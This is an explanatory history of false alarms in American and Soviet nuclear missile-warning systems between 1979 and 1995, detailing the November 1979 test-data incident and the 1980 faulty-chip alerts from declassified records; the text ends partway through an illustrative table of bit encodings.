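# False Alarms in Nuclear Missile Warning, 1979 to 1995

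## How did missile warning work, and why does it produce false alarms?

Between 1979 and 1995, warning systems in the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia produced several false alarms, meaning warnings of a missile attack when no attack was under way. On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses whether North America is under attack. On 3 and 6 June 1980 a faulty chip at NORAD put non-existent missiles into messages to other command posts. In September 1983 the Soviet satellite system, Oko, reported five American missiles when its sensors had picked up sunlight. On 25 January 1995 a research rocket from Norway set off a warning in Russia. False alarms are dangerous mostly because a state that wants the option of firing its own missiles before the enemy's warheads land must decide within minutes, on sensor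 evidence alone. American presidents have kept that option since the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records. Hart and Goldwater (1980), the two senators who investigated the June 1980 alarms, concluded in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the country had in no way come close to nuclear war. But in 1985 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

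### From launch to warning

The American warning system in 1979 consisted of sensors, computers and communication lines that processed and distributed the sensor data, and command posts where officers judged what the data meant. To see how it worked, suppose the Soviet Union simultaneously fires long-range ballistic missiles from silos on land (ICBMs) and ballistic missiles from submarines off the American coast (SLBMs).

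The first sign of a launch comes from infrared satellites. The United States kept these in geostationary orbit, where each stays above the same point on the equator. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how they detect the intense infrared light from a burning rocket motor. Each satellite spins once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of about 6,000 infrared-sensitive pixels across the visible face of the Earth. Each pixel covers a patch roughly a kilometre square. The designers chose wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, so that little sunlight reflected off low clouds or the sea reaches the satellite. The same absorption hides a missile until it reaches an altitude of 10 to 15 kilometres, which takes most ICBMs about a minute.

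An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, so this first detection leaves most of that time for a decision. SLBMs allow far less time. *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), put the flight time of a Soviet SLBM at as little as 15 minutes, and possibly less for coastal targets. The SLBMs would also arrive first and could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts that the rest of the warning depended on.

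Coastal radars were the next to detect an SLBM, within minutes of its launch. The newest was Pave Paws, a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish. Two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico. On the Pacific side, another old radar, at Mount Hebo in Oregon, was still in service in October 1979. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) records that a Pave Paws station in California later replaced it. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the coastal radars the United States had installed by the late 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning.

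Several minutes after that, the ICBMs would rise into the beams of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of large radars in the north that gave about 15 minutes of warning. Another radar, the Perimeter Acquisition Radar Attack Characterization System (PARCS), would pick them up in the last phase of their flight.

Satellites and radars overlap by design. A satellite detects the heat of a missile's motor, while a radar detects radio waves reflected by a solid object, so a natural event that looks like a missile in infrared will seldom look like one on radar too. The rule that an attack should show up on two sensors that rely on different physics is called dual phenomenology, and Hart and Goldwater treat it as fundamental to the whole design. Waiting for the second sensor leaves less time to respond. If a satellite detects an ICBM one minute after launch and a northern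 radar confirms it 15 minutes before impact, half the flight is over before officers have both reports. For an SLBM launched off the coast, waiting for the radar could take nearly all of the remaining time.

### Command posts and conferences

Four American command posts evaluated the data. NORAD's post was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had its headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. The National Military Command Center (NMCC) was in the Pentagon, and its alternate site (ANMCC) was at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

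The satellites and Pave Paws, the two sensors built to detect an SLBM attack, sent data directly to all four posts. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed the results to the other three.

| Sensor | What it detected | Approximate warning | Posts with a direct feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Plumes of ICBMs and SLBMs | 25 to 30 minutes for an ICBM | All four |
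| Pave Paws | SLBMs off the Atlantic and Pacific coasts | A few minutes | All four |
| Older coastal radars | SLBMs, including those from the Gulf of Mexico | 3 to 7 minutes | NORAD only |
| BMEWS radars | ICBMs from the north | 15 minutes | NORAD only |
| PARCS radar | ICBMs near the end of their flight | The last minutes | NORAD only |

NORAD also sent the other posts its own analysis of the SLBM data. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare two pictures of a submarine attack, one computed directly from the sensors and one from NORAD. This comparison mattered in June 1980, because the false missiles appeared only on the line from NORAD. Defense Secretary Harold Brown, in his account to President Carter of the earlier alarm in November 1979, credited the direct lines with letting officials at SAC and the NMCC notice within sixty seconds that something was wrong. His account is attached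 to a White House memorandum by Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*.

NORAD's own warning information came from a computer system called 427M. GAO counted 84 computers in it and more than ten million software instructions. One segment processed the sensor data for missile warning. Another, the communications segment, formatted and routed every message. GAO judged it the most critical element because nothing entered or left the system without it. NORAD constantly sent filler messages over the lines to the other posts to make sure they stayed open.

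When the data indicated a threat or were ambiguous, the four posts joined a formal conference call. The lowest level was the missile display conference, in which duty officers compared their data. Officers held more than 1,600 of these in 1979, most of them for routine reasons such as a change in a sensor's position. Each conference ended when NORAD's commander in chief judged whether the data showed a threat to North America.

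If a threat seemed possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference. This brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first steps to protect forces. For example, crews might ready an airborne command post for take-off so that it would survive an attack on its base. The highest level was the missile attack conference, which brought in the president, the only person with authority to release nuclear weapons. According to Hart and Goldwater, nobody had convened one by October 1980.

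Until the June 1980 alarms, SAC did not have to wait for these steps. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack, because bombers on a runway are easy targets and need several minutes to get clear. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate, according to a memoir by the former White House aide Robert Gates, quoted by the National Security Archive.

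### The Soviet counterpart

The Soviet Union had planned a similar system, but in 1979 only part of it worked. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) dates the integrated design to 1972. Satellites would detect missiles just after launch, and radars around the edge of the country would detect approaching warheads. By January 1979 early-warning radars were on duty at six sites, from the Kola Peninsula to Siberia. The Oko satellites sent their images in real time to a ground station, Serpukhov-15, about 70 kilometres from Moscow. They were designed to watch only the American ICBM fields, at a grazing angle so that a missile's plume would appear against black space. Only the radars covered SLBMs. Until 1981 the satellites flew in an experimental arrangement from which they could not detect launches at operational American bases, and they went on combat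 duty only in 1982. In 1979, Soviet officers therefore could not check radar warnings against satellite data. A warning from either kind of sensor was to go to the headquarters of the warning system, then to the General Staff, and then to the country's leader. For an SLBM aimed at Moscow, all of this had to happen within a flight time of 17 to 22 minutes.

### The detection threshold

Every sensor in a missile warning system has to distinguish missiles from other sources of similar signals. According to Forden and colleagues, a digital filter on the American satellites first removes the parts of the image that change slowly. The satellite then sends whatever remains to the ground if it is brighter than a fixed threshold. A further check compares the same patch of Earth ten seconds earlier and ten seconds later. A missile will usually have moved into another patch by then, while most natural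 flashes will have moved little.

The hard choice is where to set the threshold, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a computer gives every flash a brightness score. Background flashes, such as sunlight on high cloud or large fires, follow a bell curve around a score of 0, with a standard deviation (typical spread) of 1. Missile plumes follow a bell curve of the same width around a score of 5. The satellite detects 100,000 background flashes for every 1,000 launches.

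| Threshold | False detections out of 100,000 flashes | Missed launches out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 159 |
| 3 | 135 | 23 |
| 2 | 2,275 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 detects about 21 more launches but adds more than 2,100 false detections. No setting eliminates both errors, because the two curves overlap. Engineers can reduce both only by reducing the overlap, which is the purpose of the special wavelengths and the ten-second comparison. For a country that fears a surprise attack, a missed launch is the worse error, so the threshold stays low and people have to sort through the extra detections. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between missed launches and false detections "a continuing problem".

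Requiring a second sensor to confirm each detection can reduce false alarms. If a radar wrongly confirms one in a thousand of the satellite's false detections, for reasons unrelated to the satellite's errors, the 2,275 false detections at a threshold of 2 fall to two or three. However, officers who require both sensors will also miss any launch that the radar misses. The calculation is valid only while the two sensors err independently. A fault in a computer that handles data from both can produce a false satellite detection and a matching radar track at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables or corrupts several safeguards at once.

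Because nuclear attacks are so rare, alarms are even harder to interpret. If the chance of an attack in a given year is one in a thousand, and the system produces one convincing false alarm a year, then only about one convincing alarm in a thousand is real. An officer who knows this has good reason to doubt any warning, even a real one.

### Three sources of error

Some false alarms occur when a sensor picks up a real physical signal and the system misreads it. In October 1960 a BMEWS radar in Greenland caught echoes from the moon, which produced a report of a missile attack. On 3 October 1979 the radar at Mount Hebo picked up a spent rocket body in low orbit, close to re-entry, and generated a report of a launch and a point of impact. A call about the report reached William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel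 Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told Brzezinski that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The sunlight that the system misread in 1983 is another example. A second sensor that works on different physical principles is the natural check on such errors.

A fault inside the computers can cause a false alarm without any outside signal, as happened with the simulated attack of 1979 and the bad chip of 1980. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or a piece of communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, but this was an estimate, because NORAD had kept no records of such incidents before June 1980. When an error enters after the sensor data have arrived, a line that bypasses the faulty machine, like the direct feeds to SAC and the NMCC, helps more than additional sensors. GAO considered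 the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, but expected the sensors to keep producing false launch reports, reasoning that no design can cover every exception.

The remaining source of false alarms is a real launch that threatens nobody. On the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, Soviet forces fired four SLBMs from the area of the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as a training exercise. Early in a missile's flight, trackers can work out only a range of places where it might come down, which they call a threat fan. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported to Brzezinski that the fan of one of the four included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the NMCC convened a threat assessment conference. Neither dual phenomenology nor a direct line to the sensors prevents this kind of alarm, because a satellite and a radar can both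 correctly detect a missile that is only a test. Officers have to tell a test from an attack by the number of missiles, by their path as it becomes clearer, and by what they know of the other side's plans. Russian officers faced the same problem with the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Advance notice of a launch can settle the question if it reaches the people on duty.

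## How did a simulated attack reach live screens in November 1979?

The false alarm of 9 November 1979 started inside NORAD's computers. Data simulating a mass Soviet attack entered the part of the 427M system that processed missile warnings, and the screens in Cheyenne Mountain showed it as a real attack. The computers passed warnings on automatically, so the same missiles appeared at SAC and the NMCC. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* also lists the alternate site, the ANMCC. Brown wrote in his account to Carter, which Odom forwarded, that such warnings also went to command centres in Canada and the United Kingdom.

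### From the first alarm to the all-clear

Brown put the number of SLBMs on NORAD's display at more than 200. Documents later released by the National Security Archive give a total of 1,400 ballistic missiles. The two figures are compatible if most of the simulated missiles were ICBMs.

NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the display was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. Events followed in roughly this order, timed from the first alarm.

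| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | The simulated attack appears at NORAD and the other posts. The NMCC's deputy director for operations calls a threat assessment conference. |
| Under 1 minute | Officers at SAC and the NMCC notice that the warning does not match their direct sensor data. |
| About 1 minute | Officers at NORAD begin to notice inconsistencies too. |
| 3 minutes | The test data stops. |
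| Under 6 minutes | The conference judges the warning false. |
| 8 minutes | NORAD gives its formal assessment that no attack is under way. |

The figures of three and eight minutes come from the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, and the others come from Brown. The six-minute and eight-minute figures are probably both right, because Brown was timing the conference and NORAD may have issued its formal statement after the officers on the call had reached their decision.

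The time of day is less certain because Brown counted minutes from the first alarm and gave no clock time. UPI (2019) reports that analysts saw the missiles at 3 a.m. PBS puts the alarm shortly before 9 a.m. but does not specify whether that is Colorado time or Washington time, which is two hours ahead. The PBS time is more likely, because the 3 a.m. version comes from the story of a night-time call to Brzezinski, which the Arms Control Association places in June 1980.

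### How the sensors contradicted the screens

The officers rejected the warning because the sensors did not support it. According to Brown, the infrared satellites and their data lines were working normally and had detected none of the launches shown on NORAD's display. The radars were also working and had detected no SLBMs. The officers' ability to confirm that the sensors were working mattered because a failed satellite would also detect no launches.

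The satellites were the more important check. The coastal radars had detected nothing, which was evidence that submarines had not launched the 200 missiles. But even in a real attack, the northern radars would not have detected any ICBMs in the first six minutes, so only the satellites could have shown that none had left their silos.

The check worked because the false data had entered the system downstream of the sensor inputs. GAO located the error in the 427M segment that processed warning data. Anything that segment produced, true or false, went to the other posts, but the direct satellite lines to SAC and the NMCC bypassed it. If the testers had fed their data in at a satellite ground station, the direct lines might have carried the same false attack.

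According to the documents from 1979, duty officers and the members of the threat assessment conference assessed the warning and saw no need to bring in the president through a missile attack conference. The National Security Archive reports that when Senator Hart later asked at NORAD why nobody had told the president or the defense secretary, Lieutenant General Bruce K. Brown and the other briefers replied that NORAD officials had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the outset. Forden and colleagues gave a more dramatic account, in which American leaders looked at the raw satellite data before deciding whether to launch a massive counterstrike.

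### What the alarm set in motion

Some forces moved before the conference reached its verdict. NORAD alerted its interceptor force, and ten F-106 fighters took off. These were built to shoot down bombers and were useless against ballistic missiles. They flew from three bases in the United States and Canada, according to the *New York Times*, as cited in a later news article preserved by News Sniffer. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which the president was to direct a nuclear war, also took off from Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington, without the president or the defense secretary on board.

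On 28 November the State Department cabled an account of the alarm to its mission at NATO, to use in briefing the allies. According to the *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), "a small number" of aircraft took off, none with nuclear weapons, and their commanders recalled them within minutes. The telegram attributes the take-off to "an alert prior to that time". The political scientist Scott Sagan objected that there had been no earlier alert. But the sentence about the alert follows a statement that all commands had identified the data as false within six minutes, so the drafter may have meant only that the fighters received their orders before then.

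Accounts of the nuclear forces conflict more seriously. Forden and colleagues describe missile crews under the Great Plains who received the warning and strapped themselves into their chairs. The *New York Times* also reported that missile bases had gone on "low-level alert". Brown told Carter that nobody had activated a nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered higher alert measures for any American nuclear force, and the State Department gave the allies the same assurance. Both versions could be true if the warning reached the crews automatically and they followed their checklists without orders from above, but none of these accounts shows whether that happened. Brown also told Carter that the launches of the fighters and the command post aircraft caused him "real concern", and that the Pentagon was reviewing the procedures for both.

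### Training tape or software test?

The official documents describe a different accident from the one first reported in the press. Pentagon briefings led newspapers to report within days that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape. Many later accounts repeat this, including those by PBS and by Forden and colleagues.

| | Training-tape version | Software-test version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the data | To train crews in an exercise | To test software on the 427M computers |
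| How it reached the live display | A staff member loaded the wrong tape | By a route that investigators could not reproduce |
| Type of failure | One person's mistake | Human error, computer error or both, in a system that let test data reach live screens |
| Origin | Press briefings in November 1979 | Internal reports of 1979 and 1980, and GAO's audit of 1981 |

The evidence favours the software test. Brown secretly reported to Carter that the immediate cause was "a test attack scenario" accidentally introduced into the missile warning display. GAO found the same when it audited the 427M programme.

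The most detailed evidence comes from NORAD's own Operations Review Board, which resembled the boards that investigate aircraft accidents and spent four months on tests and analysis. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander in chief, summarised its findings in a letter to the Air Force chief of staff. The failure involved a component called the Message Generator Recorder, but after a final test on 14 February 1980 the board still could not reproduce "the precise mode of failure". Hartinger left open whether the cause was "human error, computer error, or a combination of both". Four months of testing should have been enough to establish the cause if it was only a technician using the wrong tape.

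The newspapers were partly right, however. The State Department's cable refers to a "test tape" and to part of "a recorded test scenario", so a recording of some kind was probably involved. But the newspapers misstated its purpose and were too confident about whose mistake it was. Hartinger did not rule out that an operator had made a mistake during the test.

Brown told Carter that NORAD had forbidden anyone to connect "the test computer" to the main system without advance coordination and warning to everyone concerned, which implies that the two were connected on 9 November. In a much later article for the Air Force, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, Smith writes that testers meant to use an off-line backup system but ran the scenario on the operational one by mistake. This fits the ban Brown described, but the article is a weak source. Smith also writes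 that the command centres notified the president and that Soviet forces raised their own alert in response, and the documents of 1979 support neither claim.

The remedy depends on which version is correct. NORAD could have retrained its staff and labelled its tapes if a careless technician caused the alarm, but if the cause was a test system with a path to the live display, it needed to separate the test system from the display.

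### Why NORAD tested on the live system

Hart wanted to know why NORAD had allowed development tests on 427M at all. The briefers told him that NORAD officials had recognised the danger before the alarm and recommended an auxiliary computer as an "isolated" place for testing. Their superiors had refused the request because of "lack of funds".

The need was acute because 427M was unfinished. NORAD began planning the system in 1966, when the Cheyenne Mountain complex opened, and it was due in 1976. In 1981 the Air Force expected to finish it that November, five years late. An Air Force inspector general's report put the overspend at $80 million to $100 million. GAO attributed the delays to divided management and unsuitable computers.

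Eight contractors worked on the system under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The NORAD commander asked three times, without success, for the programme's managers to move from Massachusetts to Colorado. They eventually moved in 1975, but control of the contracts stayed in Massachusetts. An independent review in 1977 recommended a single contracting manager, but the Air Force division in charge rejected the idea.

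In 1970, the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff directed NORAD to use the standard Honeywell computers and software of the Pentagon's worldwide command network. These were unsuitable because they were not designed to process data as it arrived. Programmers had to write extra, more complicated routines to make them respond fast enough. This work cost nearly $3 million a year and took almost a quarter of NORAD's resources for in-house software. The machines still lacked capacity, and NORAD had to postpone 49 specific requirements for missile warning.

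GAO's timetable also helps explain the date of the alarm. A typical upgrade took 64 months, with the last six for testing. For 427M the total was 155 months, including 26 months of testing. Counting back 26 months from the planned completion in November 1981 puts the start of testing around September 1979, about two months before the false alarm. NORAD was therefore starting a long series of tests on 427M while it relied on the same computers to warn of a real attack. GAO blamed the failure on procedures, which it later described to Congress as "lax test procedures". The Air Force spent $16 million on an off-site test facility only after the alarm.

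Until that facility was ready, the tests continued, and test data was mistaken for real data two more times. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both incidents. On 5 March 1980, technicians were checking the new Pave Paws radar in California, which was not yet in service. Two simulations ran correctly. At 19:44 Greenwich time they started a third, and the radar's computer classified one simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. NORAD convened a missile display conference a minute later.

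All participants had received 72 hours' notice of the next day's test of 427M with one of the infrared satellites. A general supervised the test, and a voice line linked the command posts. At 19:00 a data centre in Colorado told the satellite's ground station in Australia to throw a switch. The switch was set to the wrong position, so the test data went out as real. The draft for the Joint Chiefs blamed the operator in Australia, while the Pentagon's head of research, William Perry, blamed the person in Colorado who gave the order.

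No forces reacted in either case, because people who knew that a test was running recognised the error at once. The precautions had limited the damage but had not kept test data separate from live data. Brown had told Carter in November that the ban on unannounced connections had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Hartinger gave his assurance of "stringent safeguards" in his letter of 14 March, eight days after the second leak.

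### Brezhnev's complaint

The Soviet leadership learned of the November alarm from the American press, if not earlier. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, brought a message for Carter from the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Some records date the visit to 14 November, but Secretary of State Vance (1979) wrote in a memorandum dated 13 November that Dobrynin had come "today".

Brezhnev wrote that the false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow such incidents. He was most troubled by reports that nobody had told the president or the defense secretary. This meant, he wrote, that the world could find itself "on the brink of a precipice" without American leaders knowing. He wanted such errors excluded completely, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". His concern about notification could have come from a *New York Times* report excerpted in NTI's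 *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). Defense officials had told the paper, presumably as reassurance, that the alert was not urgent enough to justify notifying top officials.

Carter's officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev was sincere. NATO was to decide in December whether to deploy new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union was campaigning against them. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called the message "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". He noted that TASS, the Soviet news agency, had since taken the same line, and he wanted a sharp reply. Pentagon officials thought a draft reply by Robert Gates, then a White House aide, was much too soft. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, saw no reason to reply at all, since doing so would add another protest to an already tense relationship. Brzezinski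 wrote "he is right!!" next to Shulman's argument.

In a State Department memorandum of 16 November 1979, Shulman called the proposed reply to the Soviet message "kindergarten stuff". He wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that there was "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me". He thought it unwise to look for hidden political motives in the message, and asked whether Americans would not be worried by news of a similar false alert in the Soviet Union. His own draft called Brezhnev's concern understandable, explained that the press accounts were incomplete and misleading, and agreed that there should be no errors in such matters. It also said that the incident had shown the safeguards to be reliable, a point on which he was closer to Brown than the tone of his memorandum suggests.

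According to the National Security Archive, Vance approved the harsher version by mistake and, although he reportedly disliked it, chose not to reopen the question. Brezhnev had written personally to Carter, but on 4 December a State Department official gave the reply to a Soviet diplomat, Aleksandr Bessmertnykh. In the reply, the United States called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American strategic forces were under "reliable control". Later that month the Soviet embassy responded that the answer was not satisfactory, and that Moscow had not wanted a polemic but had written out of "profound and natural concern".

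## How did one faulty chip report thousands of missiles in 1980?

Less than six months after Moscow's last note about the November alarm, NORAD's computers again reported missiles that did not exist. The cause this time was a fault in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages, not a simulated attack. On 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980, the fault put false numbers on the displays at other command posts, while NORAD's own display stayed clear. On both days in June, SAC bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

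Most of the detail comes from three documents. Brown sent Carter the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) on 7 June. In July, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980) gave NORAD's own chronology. Hart and Goldwater's Senate report in October drew on interviews with Air Force personnel. The accounts agree in outline but differ on when NORAD told the other posts that the warning was false.

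### Six seconds on 28 May

For six seconds on 28 May, SAC's warning display showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars. At almost the same time, the display at the ANMCC in Maryland showed 9,000, far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union had. That number also disappeared within seconds. The displays at NORAD and the NMCC showed nothing.

The numbers vanished too quickly for anyone to respond, and Brown told Carter that officers had immediately recognised the event as an anomaly. NORAD began a technical investigation but had not found the cause when the numbers came back six days later. The public did not learn of the May event until the National Security Archive published a heavily censored copy of Brown's memorandum in 2012.

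### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June

The longest of the three alarms began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The table below gives times in minutes after the first false missiles appeared on SAC's display. It combines Brown's figures, Budura's clock times and the sequence of events in Hart and Goldwater's report.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes before | The NMCC's display shows missiles that the system classes as no threat. |
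| 0 | SAC's display shows two SLBMs heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rises, and it soon reaches 200. |
| About 2 | SAC's duty controller sends the alert crews to their aircraft to start engines. |
| Soon after | SAC's display clears. The crews shut down their engines but stay on board. |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs. |
| 12 | The NMCC's display shows 200 missiles. |
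| 14 | The NMCC's duty officer convenes a missile display conference. Soon afterwards the display shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly hit their targets already. |
| About 24 | The NMCC's duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference. |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off from Hawaii. |
| About 28 | NORAD formally reports that North America is not under attack. |
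| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends. |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert, and the crews return to barracks. |

SAC alerted the crews of bombers, refuelling tankers and the aircraft from which officers would direct the surviving forces after an attack. SAC's commander in chief, not the duty controller, ordered the engines shut down, according to a fact sheet that Carter read on 5 June. Brown assured Carter that no SAC aircraft had taxied or taken off.

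The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the president's converted Boeing 747, had taken off during the November alarm. This time its crew taxied into position for take-off, but by then the false SLBMs had disappeared from the NMCC's consoles, and the senior watch officer told them to hold. The Pacific Command's equivalent, code-named Blue Eagle, took off and stayed in the air for several hours. In 2012 the National Security Archive, which had only the censored copy of Brown's memorandum, described the reasons for this launch as mysterious. The fuller text shows that the Pacific Command launched the aircraft because the NMCC had convened a threat assessment conference.

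Accounts differ on whether the alarm also reached missile and submarine crews. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, wrote that about 100 B-52 crews were ordered to start their engines, land-based missile crews went on higher alert and submarines were notified. The *New York Times* had reported the same about the missile and submarine crews on 18 June 1980. The Pentagon's summary for Congress mentions only bombers, tankers and command aircraft, in general terms. Carter's national security adviser attached the summary to a memorandum, *Missile Warning Incident* (Brzezinski, 1980), and passed on its assurance that there had been "no change in overall US defense posture". As in November, a warning could have gone out to the missile crews without a formal change in posture, so the two versions do not necessarily conflict.

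### What the duty officers concluded

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had decided within minutes that the data was wrong, for three reasons. No sensor had detected a missile. The numbers did not change as they would in an attack, in which the count rises as more missiles appear and the first impacts come many minutes after launch. And the displays at SAC and the NMCC showed different numbers, although both got their data from NORAD.

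The sensor evidence was the strongest of these. The direct feeds to SAC and the NMCC, from the satellites and Pave Paws, showed no launch. SAC had no direct radar data on the supposed ICBMs, but the satellites would have detected 2,020 ICBMs leaving their silos well before the radars could detect them in flight. Absurd details, such as the 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed without exploding, only confirmed what the direct feeds had shown.

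Brown gave Carter two versions of how quickly officers reached this conclusion. On 7 June he wrote that they had known "from the beginning" that the alarm was probably false. A week later, he wrote in talking points for answering public questions that the appropriate people had recognised the false indication within two to three minutes (Brown, 1980, *False Missile Alerts*). This may be true of SAC and NORAD, but it is hard to apply to the NMCC on 3 June, where, by Brown's own chronology, the threatening missiles did not appear until minute 12. Both versions also describe only what officers believed, but bomber crews sat in their aircraft for half an hour after SAC had supposedly recognised that the alarm was false.

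Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, monitored the conference call that night and called it "eerie". Hart and Goldwater wrote that "an air of confusion" followed the decision that the data was false. The officers knew no attack was under way, but not why their screens showed one or whether the numbers would return.

### The rerun on 6 June

The next alarm came from an attempt to find the fault. After 3 June, NORAD's engineers installed a "software trap", code meant to detect the error if it recurred and stop the false message. They then returned the computers to their 3 June configuration and waited. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'* reported a Pentagon spokesman's acknowledgement at the time that the faulty computer had been left on deliberately. Brown's memorandum to Carter the next day described the trap but did not mention that NORAD had restored the faulty configuration on purpose.

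The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June despite the trap. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. Within seconds the NMCC's display showed six missiles and the ANMCC's showed 2,020. Two minutes later SAC again sounded the klaxon that sent crews to their aircraft, and the NMCC convened a missile display conference. NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing and, three and a half minutes after the first display, formally stated that there was no attack. The conference ended half a minute later. According to Budura's timeline, the false numbers continued until minute 14 and SAC ended its alert at minute 17.

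GAO listed a threat assessment conference for this date, apparently by mistake. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, informed Brzezinski that officers had kept the alarm from reaching that level. Hart and Goldwater's list of such conferences also ends at 3 June. The president's airborne command post did not move.

### Where the accounts disagree

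The three main documents conflict most on the alarm of 3 June.

| | Department of Defense (Brown) | Budura | Hart and Goldwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the first false SLBMs | Gives no clock time | 5:25, with no time zone | About 2:26 a.m. in Washington |
| First false display at the NMCC | 200 missiles at minute 12 | "Non-threat" missiles, four minutes before SAC's alarm | SLBMs, some time after SAC's ICBMs |
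| Call from SAC to NORAD at the start | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | SAC called, and NORAD reported no launches |
| NORAD's judgement | Requested after the threat assessment conference began | "False" during the first conference, with a formal answer during the second | No launches, by telephone, at the start; confirmed by NORAD's commander during the second conference |
| Take-off of the Pacific Command's aircraft | Because the threat assessment conference had convened | Shortly before NORAD's formal answer | After NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat |

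The clock times are the least important of these differences. Budura's 5:25 is an hour too early for Greenwich time, since 2:26 a.m. in Washington was 6:26 in Greenwich. Someone may have taken the time at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska, 1:25 a.m., and added the four-hour difference between Washington and Greenwich. For 6 June, Budura's 19:49 and Hart and Goldwater's 3:38 p.m. are 11 minutes apart when both are given in Greenwich time.

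The supposed telephone call is more important. If SAC's officers called NORAD as soon as the SLBMs appeared, the controller may have sent crews to their bombers after NORAD had said it had no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater place the call before the order, but they did not say whether the controller knew NORAD's answer when he gave the order.

Hart and Goldwater's account and Budura's both place the Pacific Command's emergency launch of an aircraft after NORAD had rejected the warning. In Hart and Goldwater's version, the aircraft took off after the commander responsible for warning had declared that there was no emergency. Budura's times put the take-off about two minutes before NORAD's formal answer, but after NORAD had told the missile display conference that the data was false.

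Officials also gave two different lengths for the alarms. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that each had lasted about three minutes, and the press reported the same figure. Brown's memorandum gives 33 minutes for 3 June and 17 for 6 June. Three minutes is close to the time Brown says officers took to recognise the warning as false, so his colleagues may have reported that time as the length of the whole alarm. Borning, who relied mainly on Hart and Goldwater but also used press reports, wrote that the 3 June alert was cancelled after three minutes and 12 seconds.

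### How zeros became twos

In November 1979, the false data entered the system that processed NORAD's warnings, so NORAD's own officers saw the simulated attack. In 1980, the fault occurred at a later stage, in the equipment that turned finished results into messages for the other posts.

NORAD's main computers analysed the sensor data and sent the results by separate routes to NORAD's own display and to a communications multiplexer. The multiplexer was a minicomputer that arranged the data into messages and sent them to SAC, the NMCC, the ANMCC and the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa. The system had two channels, each with its own minicomputer. The faulty minicomputer served channel B, which was in use during all three events.

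The multiplexer transmitted continuously, and when there was nothing to report, it sent the filler messages that tested the lines. NORAD had given this filler the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The computers at SAC and elsewhere automatically displayed whatever numbers a message contained. A message of zeros meant both that the line was working and that no missiles were coming.

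Then an integrated circuit in the multiplexer, a common type with the part number 74175, began to fail and replaced some of the zeros with 2s. According to Hart and Goldwater, the 2s appeared at random positions in the message and affected command posts at random. This explains why the posts saw different attacks and why the totals jumped, since each new filler message could contain a different error.

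To illustrate how small the error was, suppose the multiplexer stored each decimal digit as four bits, worth 8, 4, 2 and 1. Neither Brown nor the senators described the real encoding.

| Number sent | Bits |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 0000 0000 0000 0000 |
| 0002 | 0000 0000 0000 **0010** |
| 0200 | 0000 **0010** 0000 0000 |
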